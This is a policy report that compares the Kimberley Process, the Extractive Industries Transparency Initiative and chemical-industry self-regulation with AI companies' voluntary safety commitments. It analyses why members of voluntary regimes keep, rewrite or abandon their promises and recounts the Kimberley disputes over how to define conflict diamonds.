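# What voluntary regimes in mining, oil and diamonds show about AI companies' safety commitments

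## The extractive regimes and the AI promises

A voluntary regime is a set of rules that governments or companies choose to join and may leave without breaking a treaty or a law. Two of the best known, both dating from 2003, cover extractive industries. Under the Kimberley Process, member governments certify rough diamonds and trade them only with one another, to keep rebel armies from funding wars with diamonds. Member countries of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) publish what companies pay and what governments receive for oil, gas and minerals.

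Since 2023, AI companies have voluntarily promised governments, and sometimes only the public, that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, report what they find and hold back any model whose risks they cannot contain. The oldest of these promises is just over three years old, so there is little record to judge them by. This report compares them with the diamond and oil regimes because those have records of more than two decades.

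### The Kimberley Process

Diamonds helped pay for two African civil wars in the 1990s. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA (the National Union for the Total Independence of Angola) earned an estimated $3.7 billion from them between 1992 and 1998. The figure comes from *Is the price of diamonds too high?* (1998), a press release by Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates how natural resources fund war and corruption. The group argued that the money had let UNITA rearm during a UN-sponsored peace process. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front, whose fighters hacked the limbs off civilians, held the best diamond fields and smuggled the stones out through neighbouring countries.

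The UN Security Council first tried bans, on UNITA's diamonds in 1998 and, in July 2000, on all rough diamonds from Sierra Leone that the government there had not certified. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which wrote the diamond scheme into EU law, gives as its first reason that sanctions had stopped neither the flow of stones nor the wars. The United Nations' *General Assembly Urges States to Implement Measures to Weaken Link* (2000) records a Bangladeshi delegate's earlier explanation that one country's certificates, however reliable, matter little if rebels can carry their stones across the border. A remedy therefore had to include the countries that mined, cut and bought diamonds at the same time.

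The producing countries had their own reasons to want such a remedy. Southern African producers called the May 2000 meeting in Kimberley, South Africa, that gave the process its name, and South Africa introduced the General Assembly resolution that backed it that December. Its delegate stressed that conflict stones made up only about 4% of the world diamond market and that thousands of families depended on the rest. That figure suited producers, but Angola, which had suffered far more from the trade, quoted it too. The diamond industry, also worried about its reputation, set up the World Diamond Council in Antwerp in July 2000 to represent it. Governments adopted the finished scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and it came into force on 1 January 2003.

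Under the scheme, an exporter takes a parcel of rough diamonds to a government-designated authority. The authority checks the parcel, makes sure the stones go into a tamper-resistant container and validates a numbered, forgery-resistant certificate. The certificate lists the weight in carats, the value in US dollars, the exporter and importer, and the country of origin if all the stones come from one country. Officials at the destination check the seal, compare the contents with the certificate and confirm receipt to the exporting authority. In the EU, they may open every container or only those selected by risk analysis. Members may not admit a shipment without a valid certificate or trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme.

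Diamond certification relies on paper because nobody can reliably tell from a stone where it was mined. The Kimberley Process acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on a method. A certificate is therefore only as reliable as the officials who first validate it. It covers a shipment rather than a single stone, and only rough diamonds, so a polished diamond in a ring has no Kimberley certificate. For polished diamonds, the industry has its own system, in which each seller writes a guarantee on the invoice.

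The certificate keeps out conflict diamonds, which the scheme defines as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance war against a legitimate government. Members again failed to agree on a new definition when they met in New Delhi in December 2026, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*.

By this definition the trade has nearly vanished. The Kimberley Process puts conflict diamonds at less than 0.1% of world production, against the 4% of the market that delegates quoted in 2000. It is unclear how much of that fall the certificate caused. Mitchell (2012), in *A more formal engagement*, pointed out that the wars in Sierra Leone and Angola were over before the scheme began, so its ability to cut off a rebel army's money was largely untested. Mitchell, who had audited China and Lebanon for the scheme, did credit it with helping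 poor governments collect tax on diamond exports by forcing them through an official checkpoint. That is a real achievement, though not the one the scheme advertises.

The Kimberley Process's members are governments, which it calls participants. There were 60 in December 2026, representing 86 countries because the EU counts as one, according to IANS's report from the New Delhi meeting, *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). In 2013 there were 55, representing 81 countries. The chair rotates among governments each year, and Ghana takes over from India for 2027.

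Industry and campaigners attend as observers. The World Diamond Council represents the trade, and a Civil Society Coalition represents non-governmental organisations. The Diamond Development Initiative and the African Diamond Producers Association are also observers. The observers join working groups and the teams that visit member countries, so people often describe the process as a partnership between governments, industry and civil society. But governments hold the right to decide, according to the World Diamond Council's *Kimberley Process*.

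### The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative

Countries rich in oil or minerals often stay poor and badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One suspected cause is that citizens cannot see what companies pay their government for the right to extract. The EITI grew out of this concern. If companies publish their payments and the government publishes its receipts, citizens can at least see any gap between the two.

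Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, launched the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) at a UN summit in Johannesburg in September 2002, and Britain's Department for International Development led its early work. The founding conference met in London on 17 June 2003. Its text, EITI's *Statement of Principles and Agreed Actions* (2003), gives the aim as more transparency over payments and revenues in countries that depend heavily on oil, gas and mining, and encourages governments, companies and campaigners to "work together voluntarily".

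Three months before the Johannesburg summit, campaigners launched Publish What You Pay. According to Global Witness, the campaign wanted stock market and accounting rules that would require companies to disclose their payments. Companies would then have had to publish wherever they operated, whether or not the host government supported openness. The EITI instead depends on the host country's decision to take part.

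The EITI's members are therefore countries. In March 2026, the EITI's *Countries* listed 55 implementing countries, from Chad and Mongolia to Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom. Six were suspended at the time. Burkina Faso has since decided to leave (Levalois, 2026, *Industries extractives : Le Burkina Faso justifie son retrait de l’Initiative ITIE*). From time to time, the EITI assesses each member against its rulebook, the Standard, in a process called Validation.

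Companies and campaigners have a stronger position in the EITI than in the Kimberley Process. They sit on the EITI Board, its main decision-making body, with implementing countries, supporting countries and institutional investors. The Board has 20 representatives and decides by consensus. Six of its members represent companies, a category that includes oil and gas firms, mining firms and financial institutions. Companies and campaigners can therefore help judge whether a government has met the Standard, which they could not do as Kimberley observers.

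### What the AI companies have promised

The first joint promises went to the White House. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024, which made sixteen. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the companies said they would do:

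- test models by attacking them, with their own staff and with outsiders ("red-teaming"), for risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks;
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model, from theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses;
- develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images;
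- report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on harms to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so it did not cover the products the companies were already selling. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

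At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that a larger and more international group of sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the sixteen had already joined the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The newcomers included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu from China, and xAI.

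Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if it reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

These thresholds appear in the companies' own policies. A frontier safety framework is a company's statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), eight months before Seoul. Under the October 2024 text, once a model reached certain capability thresholds, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards, including filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and tighter security around the model weights. Only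 the company that wrote a framework signs it, and that company can rewrite it. Anthropic had issued eight versions by May 2026.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" here means AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

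### Three meanings of "voluntary"

Governments and companies call all of these arrangements voluntary, which can mean that members are free to join, free to leave, or free of legal penalty while they belong. A regime can grant one of these freedoms and withhold another, as the Kimberley Process does.

The Kimberley Process is legally voluntary. Any applicant "willing and able" to meet its requirements can join, and no treaty compels a country to join or stay. But the governments that negotiated the scheme represented practically all international trade in rough diamonds, and they agreed not to trade with outsiders. A diamond-mining country that stays out or leaves therefore has almost nobody to sell to lawfully.

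The Kimberley Process is voluntary for governments but legally binding on diamond dealers in the countries that join. The text that governments adopted "recommends" its provisions and says throughout what each participant "should" do, which includes passing laws with penalties for breaking the rules. AWDC's *The Kimberley Process*, a guide from the Antwerp diamond trade, explains that countries may choose whether to join, but must write the minimum requirements into national law if they do. IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberly Process* (2013), by a non-governmental organisation, likewise describes rules that bind through domestic law without a binding treaty. A dealer who brings an uncertified parcel into Antwerp is therefore subject to customs law, and officials will detain the parcel.

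The EITI is looser. Burkina Faso's cabinet could decide to leave and replace it with a national transparency office, and eight other countries, including the United States and Azerbaijan, have withdrawn or lost their membership. The Board can suspend or delist a country, which hurts the government's reputation but doesn't stop it from selling its oil.

The AI promises, as the companies made them, are voluntary in all three senses. No company had to sign. None of the Seoul signatories promised to refuse business with a firm that stayed out, so such a firm faces nothing comparable to exclusion from the diamond trade. The Seoul text also lets a signatory change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures carry no penalties for non-compliance, and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the White House commitments of 2023.

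The Kimberley Process also differs from AI pledges in who makes the promise. Governments join it and then restrain their diamond dealers, who have no choice. An AI company that signs a pledge promises to restrain its own business, with no official to enforce the promise.

This matters little until keeping a promise would mean losing money, a lead over competitors or control over one's own affairs. The promiser may then prefer to break the promise, rewrite it or leave. Governments in the diamond and oil regimes have repeatedly faced that choice. Each regime has several parts, and some can fail while others hold: the people who write the rules, the reports that members publish, the checks by outsiders, the penalties, the terms of exit, and any law that backs them. Which of these parts last under pressure, and do the AI promises have them?

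## When a member keeps, breaks, rewrites or leaves a voluntary promise

A small model helps show how a regime's design makes a member more likely to keep its promise, break it, rewrite it into a less demanding one, or leave openly. The numbers are invented for illustration.

- m is the value of membership, such as access to a market, aid or a good name.
- c is the cost of keeping the promise, and c′ the cost of keeping a weakened version.
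- p is the chance that someone establishes a breach.
- s is the extra penalty for a breach, on top of losing the membership.
- r is the cost of leaving openly.
- e is the cost of rewriting the promise, including any embarrassment.

A member that keeps its promise gets m − c. A member that breaks it saves c, but with probability p someone establishes the breach and it loses both m and s, so on average it gets m − p(m + s). A member that rewrites the promise gets m − c′ − e, and one that leaves gets −r. The table uses m = 10, s = 5, r = 3, c′ = 2 and e = 1.

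| Choice | Payoff | c = 4, p = 0.2 | c = 4, p = 0.5 | c = 14, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | m − c | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| Cheat | m − p(m + s) | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewrite | m − c′ − e | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Leave | −r | −3 | −3 | −3 |

If the chance of exposure, p, is one in five, cheating yields 7 and honesty yields 6. If better inspectors raise p to one in two, cheating yields only 2.5. Keeping the promise is better than cheating once p exceeds c/(m + s), here 4/15, or a little over one in four. This is the usual argument for inspection, and it is correct but incomplete.

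But rewriting still has a payoff of 7. It beats keeping whenever the saving, c − c′, is larger than e. Neither p nor s affects that comparison, because a member that has openly rewritten its promise has no breach to hide. Nor does m, provided that outsiders value the weaker promise as much as the old one. So checking alone does not stop a member from weakening a promise it can edit itself. Kimberley members decide by consensus, which makes e very high for any single government that wants easier rules. An AI company can edit its own frontier safety framework without anyone's agreement, as Anthropic has done several times.

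Suppose a competitor pulls ahead and every delay loses customers, so that keeping the promise costs 14 instead of 4. Keeping it now yields −4, which is worse than leaving at −3, so a member whose principles rule out cheating and rewriting would leave. Any other member would rewrite, and the advantage of rewriting over keeping has grown from 1 to 11. (If competition also raised c′ to 7, rewriting would yield 2 and cheating would narrowly win.) With p at 0.5, the regime could hold members to the original promise only with a penalty above 18, a rewriting cost above 12 and an exit cost above 4. It would need all three, because a member deterred from one of these options could still choose another.

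In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Early in 2025 it removed the commitment, citing competition and geopolitics, as Wildeford recounted that February in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

The model leaves out some reasons why firms break or keep rules. Potoski and Prakash (2013) point out in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, that some firms break rules because they lack the staff or knowledge to follow them, and that others may comply because a norm has taken hold. Also, m is not really fixed, because the regime's name loses its value for all members if enough of them cheat.

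Suspicion is also not enough to establish a breach. By 2001, UN reports had named several companies for bringing diamonds into Belgium under false declarations. Diamond exchanges around the world had threatened to expel anyone who dealt in conflict diamonds, yet the companies received nothing worse than a letter of reprimand. According to *Dirty Diamonds* (Smillie 2002), a study by a researcher closely involved in the campaign, industry leaders explained that no law defined a conflict diamond, so an expelled dealer could sue. As a result, p stayed close to zero even though the companies had been publicly named.

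### What made membership worth having

In 2000 the world's jewellers sold $57.6 billion of diamond jewellery, made from rough stones worth about $7.5 billion, and they had a great deal to lose if buyers came to associate diamonds with mutilated children. World Vision, a Christian aid charity, ran a television advertisement after the last 2001 episode of *The West Wing* in which the actor who played the president spoke over pictures of child amputees. Reuters Events, a business publication, wrote around 2010 that the threat of a boycott had forced the industry to act. Smillie's account differs slightly: no responsible campaign group called for a boycott, since many poor people would have suffered, but there was dark talk of "seal hunt" and "fur trade", and dealers feared a boycott anyway.

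The Kimberley ban on trading with outsiders gave governments a more durable reason to join. In the model's terms, it put nearly all of a diamond-mining country's lawful exports into m, and their loss into r. The ban also puts more pressure on outsiders with each country that joins, because they lose another buyer. It therefore needs the big markets to join from the start. Americans bought about half of the world's gem diamonds, and two bills introduced in Congress in 2000 and 2001 would have barred diamonds from any country outside an international certification scheme. No such scheme existed yet, which gave exporting countries good reason to build one quickly.

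Smuggling weakens this incentive, because a country outside the scheme can send its stones into a member state. Smillie estimated that at least 20% of the rough diamonds sold each year were in some way illicit. Still, Reuters Events attributed governments' willingness to join to how little they had to do, because worries about sovereignty had kept human rights out of the definition of a conflict diamond.

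The EITI cannot bar countries from a market. Its members instead gain favour with donors and investors, who can treat membership as a sign that a government means to reform. *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* (Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, 2017) reviewed 45 studies of the initiative, including one that tested statistically which countries join. Countries that depend on aid were among the keenest to join, and the reputation they gained appeared to bring in more aid. Resource-rich, highly corrupt countries showed less interest.

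Membership figures fit that finding. Among countries that drew more than 20% of their GDP from natural resources in 2013, 60% of those with resource income under $1,000 per person belonged to the EITI, compared with 33% of those with more. Angola, whose secrecy over oil money had prompted Global Witness to campaign for transparency, had still not joined by early 2016. A government with enough oil does not need the donors, so its m is small. A government may also get some of the benefit of joining just by announcing that it intends to. Uganda announced its intention to join in 2008 and was still not a candidate eight years later.

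### Who joins when nobody checks

The countries that most needed the EITI tended to stay out. In the American chemical industry, by contrast, the dirtier firms were more likely to join a voluntary programme. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the people its organisers least want, as when sick people are the most eager to buy health insurance. Poor performers may join a voluntary regime because membership makes them look like everyone else.

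The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and Americans' opinion of the whole industry was sinking. Polls showed that the public, except people living near a plant, did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless firms hurt the reputation of careful ones. The association made all its members adopt more than 100 management practices, but these governed procedures rather than results. A firm had to keep reducing waste, but it chose the amount, and using less office paper could count. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify. Nearly a decade later, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

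King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested which firms belonged to the programme and whether it made them cleaner. They used the yearly emissions figures that American law requires factories to report, for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. So were large firms and firms with well-known names, which had the most to gain from a better reputation for the industry.

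Membership did not appear to help. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept their old pace. In one of King and Lenox's statistical models, members did significantly worse than non-members, but in another, which followed the same firms over time, the difference was not significant. They concluded that the programme had probably not made members improve faster, and were cautious about saying that it had slowed them down.

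King and Lenox called the mechanism a "smoke screen". Without a common programme, each firm would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Shared membership hides those differences. After an accident, a member can also cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice.

King and Lenox's evidence that firms joined Responsible Care to hide poor environmental performance is weaker. The trade association required its members to take part, so many of the firms counted as members in 1990 had joined the association before the programme existed. Firms that entered between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than non-members, but so were the firms that left, and King and Lenox did not find that polluters were rushing to join or clean firms rushing to leave. They also acknowledged that members might simply have reported their emissions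 more carefully.

In a later reply, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that one of King and Lenox's models did not separate the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joins, and that the other relied on the few plants that changed status. They looked for something that would push a firm to join without changing conditions at the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a factory in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, so it joins, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member although nothing has changed there. Plants like the one in Louisiana show the effect of membership by itself.

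*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable non-member plants from 1988 to 2001. The earlier working paper had found an increase of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the calculation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither paper found that the average member plant polluted less.

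The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller figure of 0.66. The contrast with pollution fits the model. An explosion destroys the firm's own plant, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Avoiding explosions therefore offsets part of what the firm spends on preventing them, so the net c of that promise is low.

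Responding to King and Lenox's research on Responsible Care, an industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme had third-party verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

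From 2005, the reformed programme required members to obtain certification from an outside party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. One likely reason is that certifiers examined how a firm managed itself rather than how much it emitted. Raising p achieves little if a member can easily satisfy the promise.

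### Voluntary regimes as clubs

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, two political scientists, have a more hopeful theory of when voluntary programmes work. They treat each programme as a club. A club good is something that many members can use at once but outsiders can't have, like a golf course. An environmental programme, or "green club", offers its members the use of its name, which signals to customers, regulators and neighbours that a firm has done more than the law requires. In return, members mainly have to meet the club's standards, and they have a reason to do so only if outsiders can't share the benefit.

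The sponsors of such a club must balance strict standards against the number of members, because stricter standards make membership better evidence of good conduct but deter some firms from joining. They also need outside audits, published results and sanctions, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords", to deter members from using the club's name while ignoring its rules.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested the idea on ISO 14001, an international standard that requires a plant to set up a system for managing its effect on the environment, usually with yearly outside audits. Setup and auditing cost each plant between $25,000 and more than $100,000. They studied 3,709 American plants, 151 of them certified, and measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 during which regulators listed each plant as breaking clean-air rules.

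The study first estimated how likely each plant was to join, then compared compliance after adjusting for that. The plants most likely to join had middling compliance records. Certification cut the time a plant spent breaking the rules by an estimated seven percentage points, or about 25 days a year. But the reported averages are only about one point apart, at 11.4% of the time for certified plants and 12.5% for the rest. Most of the seven-point benefit therefore depends on the statistical adjustment being right.

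Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 worked and Responsible Care did not. Later studies of certification in Responsible Care suggest the explanation is not that simple. Another difference is that the ISO study measured compliance with laws that inspectors were already enforcing. Potoski and Prakash did not claim that the standard would still work if the mandatory rules were weaker.

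### What an AI company gains by promising

No AI pledge closes a market to companies that stay out, and no donor rewards those that join. Wildeford names three other things that might give AI companies a reason to keep their word: their reputation, the threat of government action if they backslide, and negligence law. Under club theory, the hard test for each is whether companies that never signed also get the benefit.

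The threat of regulation does badly on this test. If voluntary pledges persuade legislators to wait, every AI company gains the delay, including those that promised nothing. A large company might still find it worthwhile to help secure the delay, just as King and Lenox expected a firm the size of Du Pont to support its industry's reputation while others took a free ride. But the delay rewards a company for having a pledge that legislators believe in, which is not quite the same as keeping it. There is a precedent for such a delay in the oil industry, where Rustad and colleagues say that the EITI may have held back compulsory disclosure of payments, partly because opponents could argue that a voluntary scheme was already dealing with the problem.

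Wildeford cites legal scholars who argue that courts in negligence cases judge reasonable care partly by what an industry commonly does, so a widely followed safety practice could count against a company that neglects it. That would apply whether or not the company had signed a commitment, so it gives no particular reason to sign. King and Lenox saw that a member could instead use its membership as a defence after an accident.

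That leaves reputation, the only benefit that belongs solely to the company that promises. It depends on outsiders being able to tell who keeps the promise. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Potoski and Prakash also warn that sponsors may earn a reputation for strict standards and then quietly dilute them, which amounts to rewriting the promise while keeping the reputation. They consider a shared programme somewhat safer than one company's policy, because its rules are harder to change.

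King and Lenox used nuclear power as a contrasting case to show that a threat from government can be strong enough to hold a voluntary regime together. American reactor operators have their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It has twice passed its private assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were few operators, and regulation limited the competition between them. The leading AI companies are also few, but they compete hard, which raises c.

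## Who writes the rules and decides what they cover

Inspectors can only find breaches of rules that exist, so the people who write a regime's rules decide which harms count as breaches. Political scientists call it capture when those people are the ones the rules ought to restrain. Companies are usually the ones suspected of this, but in the diamond scheme governments have had far more control over the rules than the trade has.

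### How one government can stop a change

The governments in the Kimberley Process decide by consensus, and they also need consensus to amend the scheme, according to *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008). Under the *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003), consensus means that no government present formally objects, so a government that stays silent or away cannot block a decision. If a government objects, the chair holds consultations, but members cannot settle the matter by a vote.

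One government can veto agenda items as well as final decisions, because members adopt the agenda at the start of each annual meeting, called the plenary. Even if a third of the members ask for a special session, one member can block it by objecting in writing within fourteen working days. Changing these procedures also requires a plenary decision. Industry and campaigners may speak, make proposals and suggest amendments, but they have no power to object.

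Members of the Kimberley Process can fail even to agree on a chair. In 2025 Israel blocked Qatar's bid to lead the process the following year, and Zimbabwe volunteered and then withdrew. The United Arab Emirates offered to stay for a third consecutive year, but South Africa objected. The 2003 rules limit a chair to two years in a row. The November plenary in Dubai ended without a chair for 2026, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025). India eventually took the job.

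There are serious arguments for requiring consensus. The ban on trading with outsiders needs nearly every diamond country to belong to the scheme, and governments join more readily when nobody can outvote them. Consensus also lets a single government stop a majority of producing countries from narrowing the definition of a conflict diamond or dropping the certificates. Nobody has weakened the definition since 2003.

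Nobody has strengthened it either. Campaigners warned about this while governments were still negotiating the scheme, according to IMPACT's 2017 briefing *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds*. IMPACT is a Canadian group that helped expose the trade in conflict diamonds.

### What counts as a conflict diamond

On its website, the Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as only those that finance rebels. The definition refers to United Nations resolutions from the years of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, and it fits those wars well.

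The Kimberley Process definition of conflict diamonds does not cover soldiers shooting people who dig for diamonds, security company guards beating them, army officers running pits for their own profit, or one state invading another.

In 2012, when the United States held the chair, campaigners tried to widen the definition of conflict diamonds to cover all conflict and violence connected with diamonds, whoever was responsible. Their representative, Alan Martin, argued that government forces and private guards had replaced insurgents as the cause of most of the violence in diamond mining (Lee, 2012, *Restrictions on Zimbabwe diamonds eased*). After months of negotiation, members could not agree at the plenary in Washington. At the same meeting they let special monitoring lapse at Zimbabwe's Marange fields, where there had been allegations of violence.

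Many producing countries saw the proposal as a threat. In a question-and-answer sheet issued that year, the Kimberley Process chair addressed the charge that a new definition was a way to dictate to developing countries and deny them the use of their resources. The chair replied that a credible scheme would put all producers on an equal footing. IMPACT says that South Africa, India, China and Russia were among the governments that blocked attempts to add respect for human rights to the scheme's minimum standards.

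The next attempt had the industry's support. In 2018 the World Diamond Council published a definition that covered diamonds used by "public security forces" or private armed groups to enrich themselves through extortion, dispossession and similar abuses, as well as diamonds obtained through forced labour or systematic violence. Canada put the proposal to the plenary in Brussels, according to *WDC Issues Definition of Conflict Diamonds*, from the diamond trade publisher Rapaport. Campaigners also backed it, but IPIS, a Belgian research institute in their coalition, wrote that other governments strongly resisted it. A year later, in New Delhi, the plenary ended a three-year review and recorded that it had found no consensus.

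The companies that sell diamonds had asked for a rule covering soldiers and police, but governments rejected it. The dealers had reason to support it because they suffer when customers associate diamonds with violence, and a rule about how armies behave places little direct burden on them. The governments would have had to answer for their own forces.

By 2025 the industry was supporting a milder text. That May the African Diamond Producers Association, which speaks for the continent's producing countries, proposed extending the definition of conflict diamonds beyond rebels to other armed groups and people under UN sanctions. Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Makes Headway in Expanding ‘Conflict Diamond’ Definition* reported that the World Diamond Council welcomed the proposal. The version that reached the Dubai plenary covered militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military and security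 companies and "other non-state actors", but not governments. It also added systematic or widespread violence to the list of offences and mentioned protecting mining communities for the first time.

The EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, Switzerland and Ukraine refused it for that reason. The Emirati chair complained that a "very small minority" had stopped a text endorsed by 30 countries, including every African one present. *Sunk* (2025), in the trade publication IDEX Online, counted the same six delegations as 32 dissenting countries because it included each of the EU's 27 members.

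African producers, Russia and Russia's allies also refused to accept the Western wording, which included state forces. The producers' association said it would intrude on members' sovereignty and politicise the scheme. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, told JCK that treaties never use the term "state actors" and that the process should follow the UN's language on non-state armed groups. In its closing speech, published as *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition rejected the idea that one bloc was to blame, saying "Vetoes came from all sides."

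Under a consensus rule, the old text stays when two blocs reject each other's drafts. Both sides said in Dubai that the 2003 definition was too narrow, but it remained in place. This was clearly a loss for the African producers, while the Western governments seem to have preferred no change to a partial one. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that still certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. He thought everyone had known from the start that the attempt was hopeless, though Zerouki said they had come extremely close.

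Campaigners opposed the African draft for a different reason. Jaff Bamenjo, who led their coalition, argued that a definition condemning violence by militias but not by governments would lower the standard. His argument is strong in principle, but the practical choice was harder. The draft would have brought private guards and mercenaries under the rules after more than twenty years, and the coalition itself said it had spent eight years pushing for the wording on systematic violence. If Martin was right in 2012 that state and private forces did most of the harm, the draft covered private forces but not state forces.

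Members tried again at a plenary in New Delhi that opened on 30 November 2026. Ronnie VanderLinden, the new president of the World Diamond Council, told the opening session that governments did not need another three years of talks, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. On 4 December VanderLinden confirmed that the question was still open and promised to raise it with Ghana, the next chair. He did not name the governments that had prevented agreement. The meeting did adopt four decisions, IANS reported. Two concerned the secretariat's money, one named a future chair, and one covered who leads when there is no vice-chair.

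The industry has a commercial reason to keep asking for the change. Demand and prices for natural diamonds have been falling, and Ellah Muchemwa, who runs the African producers' association, said the process mattered to consumer confidence. Jeweller's *Kimberley Process critics highlight structural flaws* quotes Zerouki's complaint to The Times that any government could veto the change for reasons unrelated to diamonds.

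A wider definition would also have changed less than either side suggested, because someone would still have to decide which stones meet it. Campaigners pointed out in Dubai that this decision would need consensus too, and that someone would veto it. The 2003 rules do not require an accused government to stand aside.

### Russian diamonds

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested both the definition and the veto. Alrosa, which is partly owned by the Russian state, mined about 30% of the world's rough diamonds in 2021, according to Mining Weekly's *Civil society group flays diamond watchdog over Russia stalemate*. Sales of its diamonds could help pay for a war against another member of the Kimberley Process. But the Russian army is not a rebel movement, so the diamonds could still be exported with valid conflict-free certificates.

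Ukraine, the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States asked only to discuss redefining "conflict diamonds" at a June 2022 meeting in Botswana, not to impose a penalty. Russia objected, with support from Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali, according to letters seen by Reuters, and the request failed (*Russia blocks effort to redefine 'conflict diamonds' at Botswana meeting*, BusinessLIVE, 2022).

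The Western governments tried again before the November plenary, also in Botswana. Canada wrote that the scheme could not remain a credible guarantor if it refused to consider whether Russia's exports were financing the invasion. The United States asked whether Russia should go on chairing two working groups. Armenia and Venezuela joined the governments writing in Russia's defence, some of which said the process had become politicised. According to the official communiqué, quoted in Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Rejects Efforts to Put Russia on Agenda* (2022), the plenary did not discuss the issue because of "divergent opinions" about whether the letters fell within the scheme's mandate. The European Commission's *The Plenary of the Kimberly Process adopts a final Communiqué in Botswana* (2022) reports that Russia and Belarus had used the consensus rules to object.

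Edward Asscher, who then led the World Diamond Council, told the meeting that a war between two sovereign states clearly fell outside the mandate. He read the text correctly. Supporters of a discussion could reply that members write the mandate and should be able to discuss changing it, but under the rules members needed Russia's agreement to do so.

The dispute has since affected everything else. After the Dubai meeting, the EU's spokesperson regretted that members had again been unable to discuss Russia's diamonds, which the EU put at about a third of world production. According to the campaigners' closing statement in IDEX Online, members in New Delhi could not agree "whether to even acknowledge concerns" about the diamonds' role in the war. Armenia will take over the chair in 2028.

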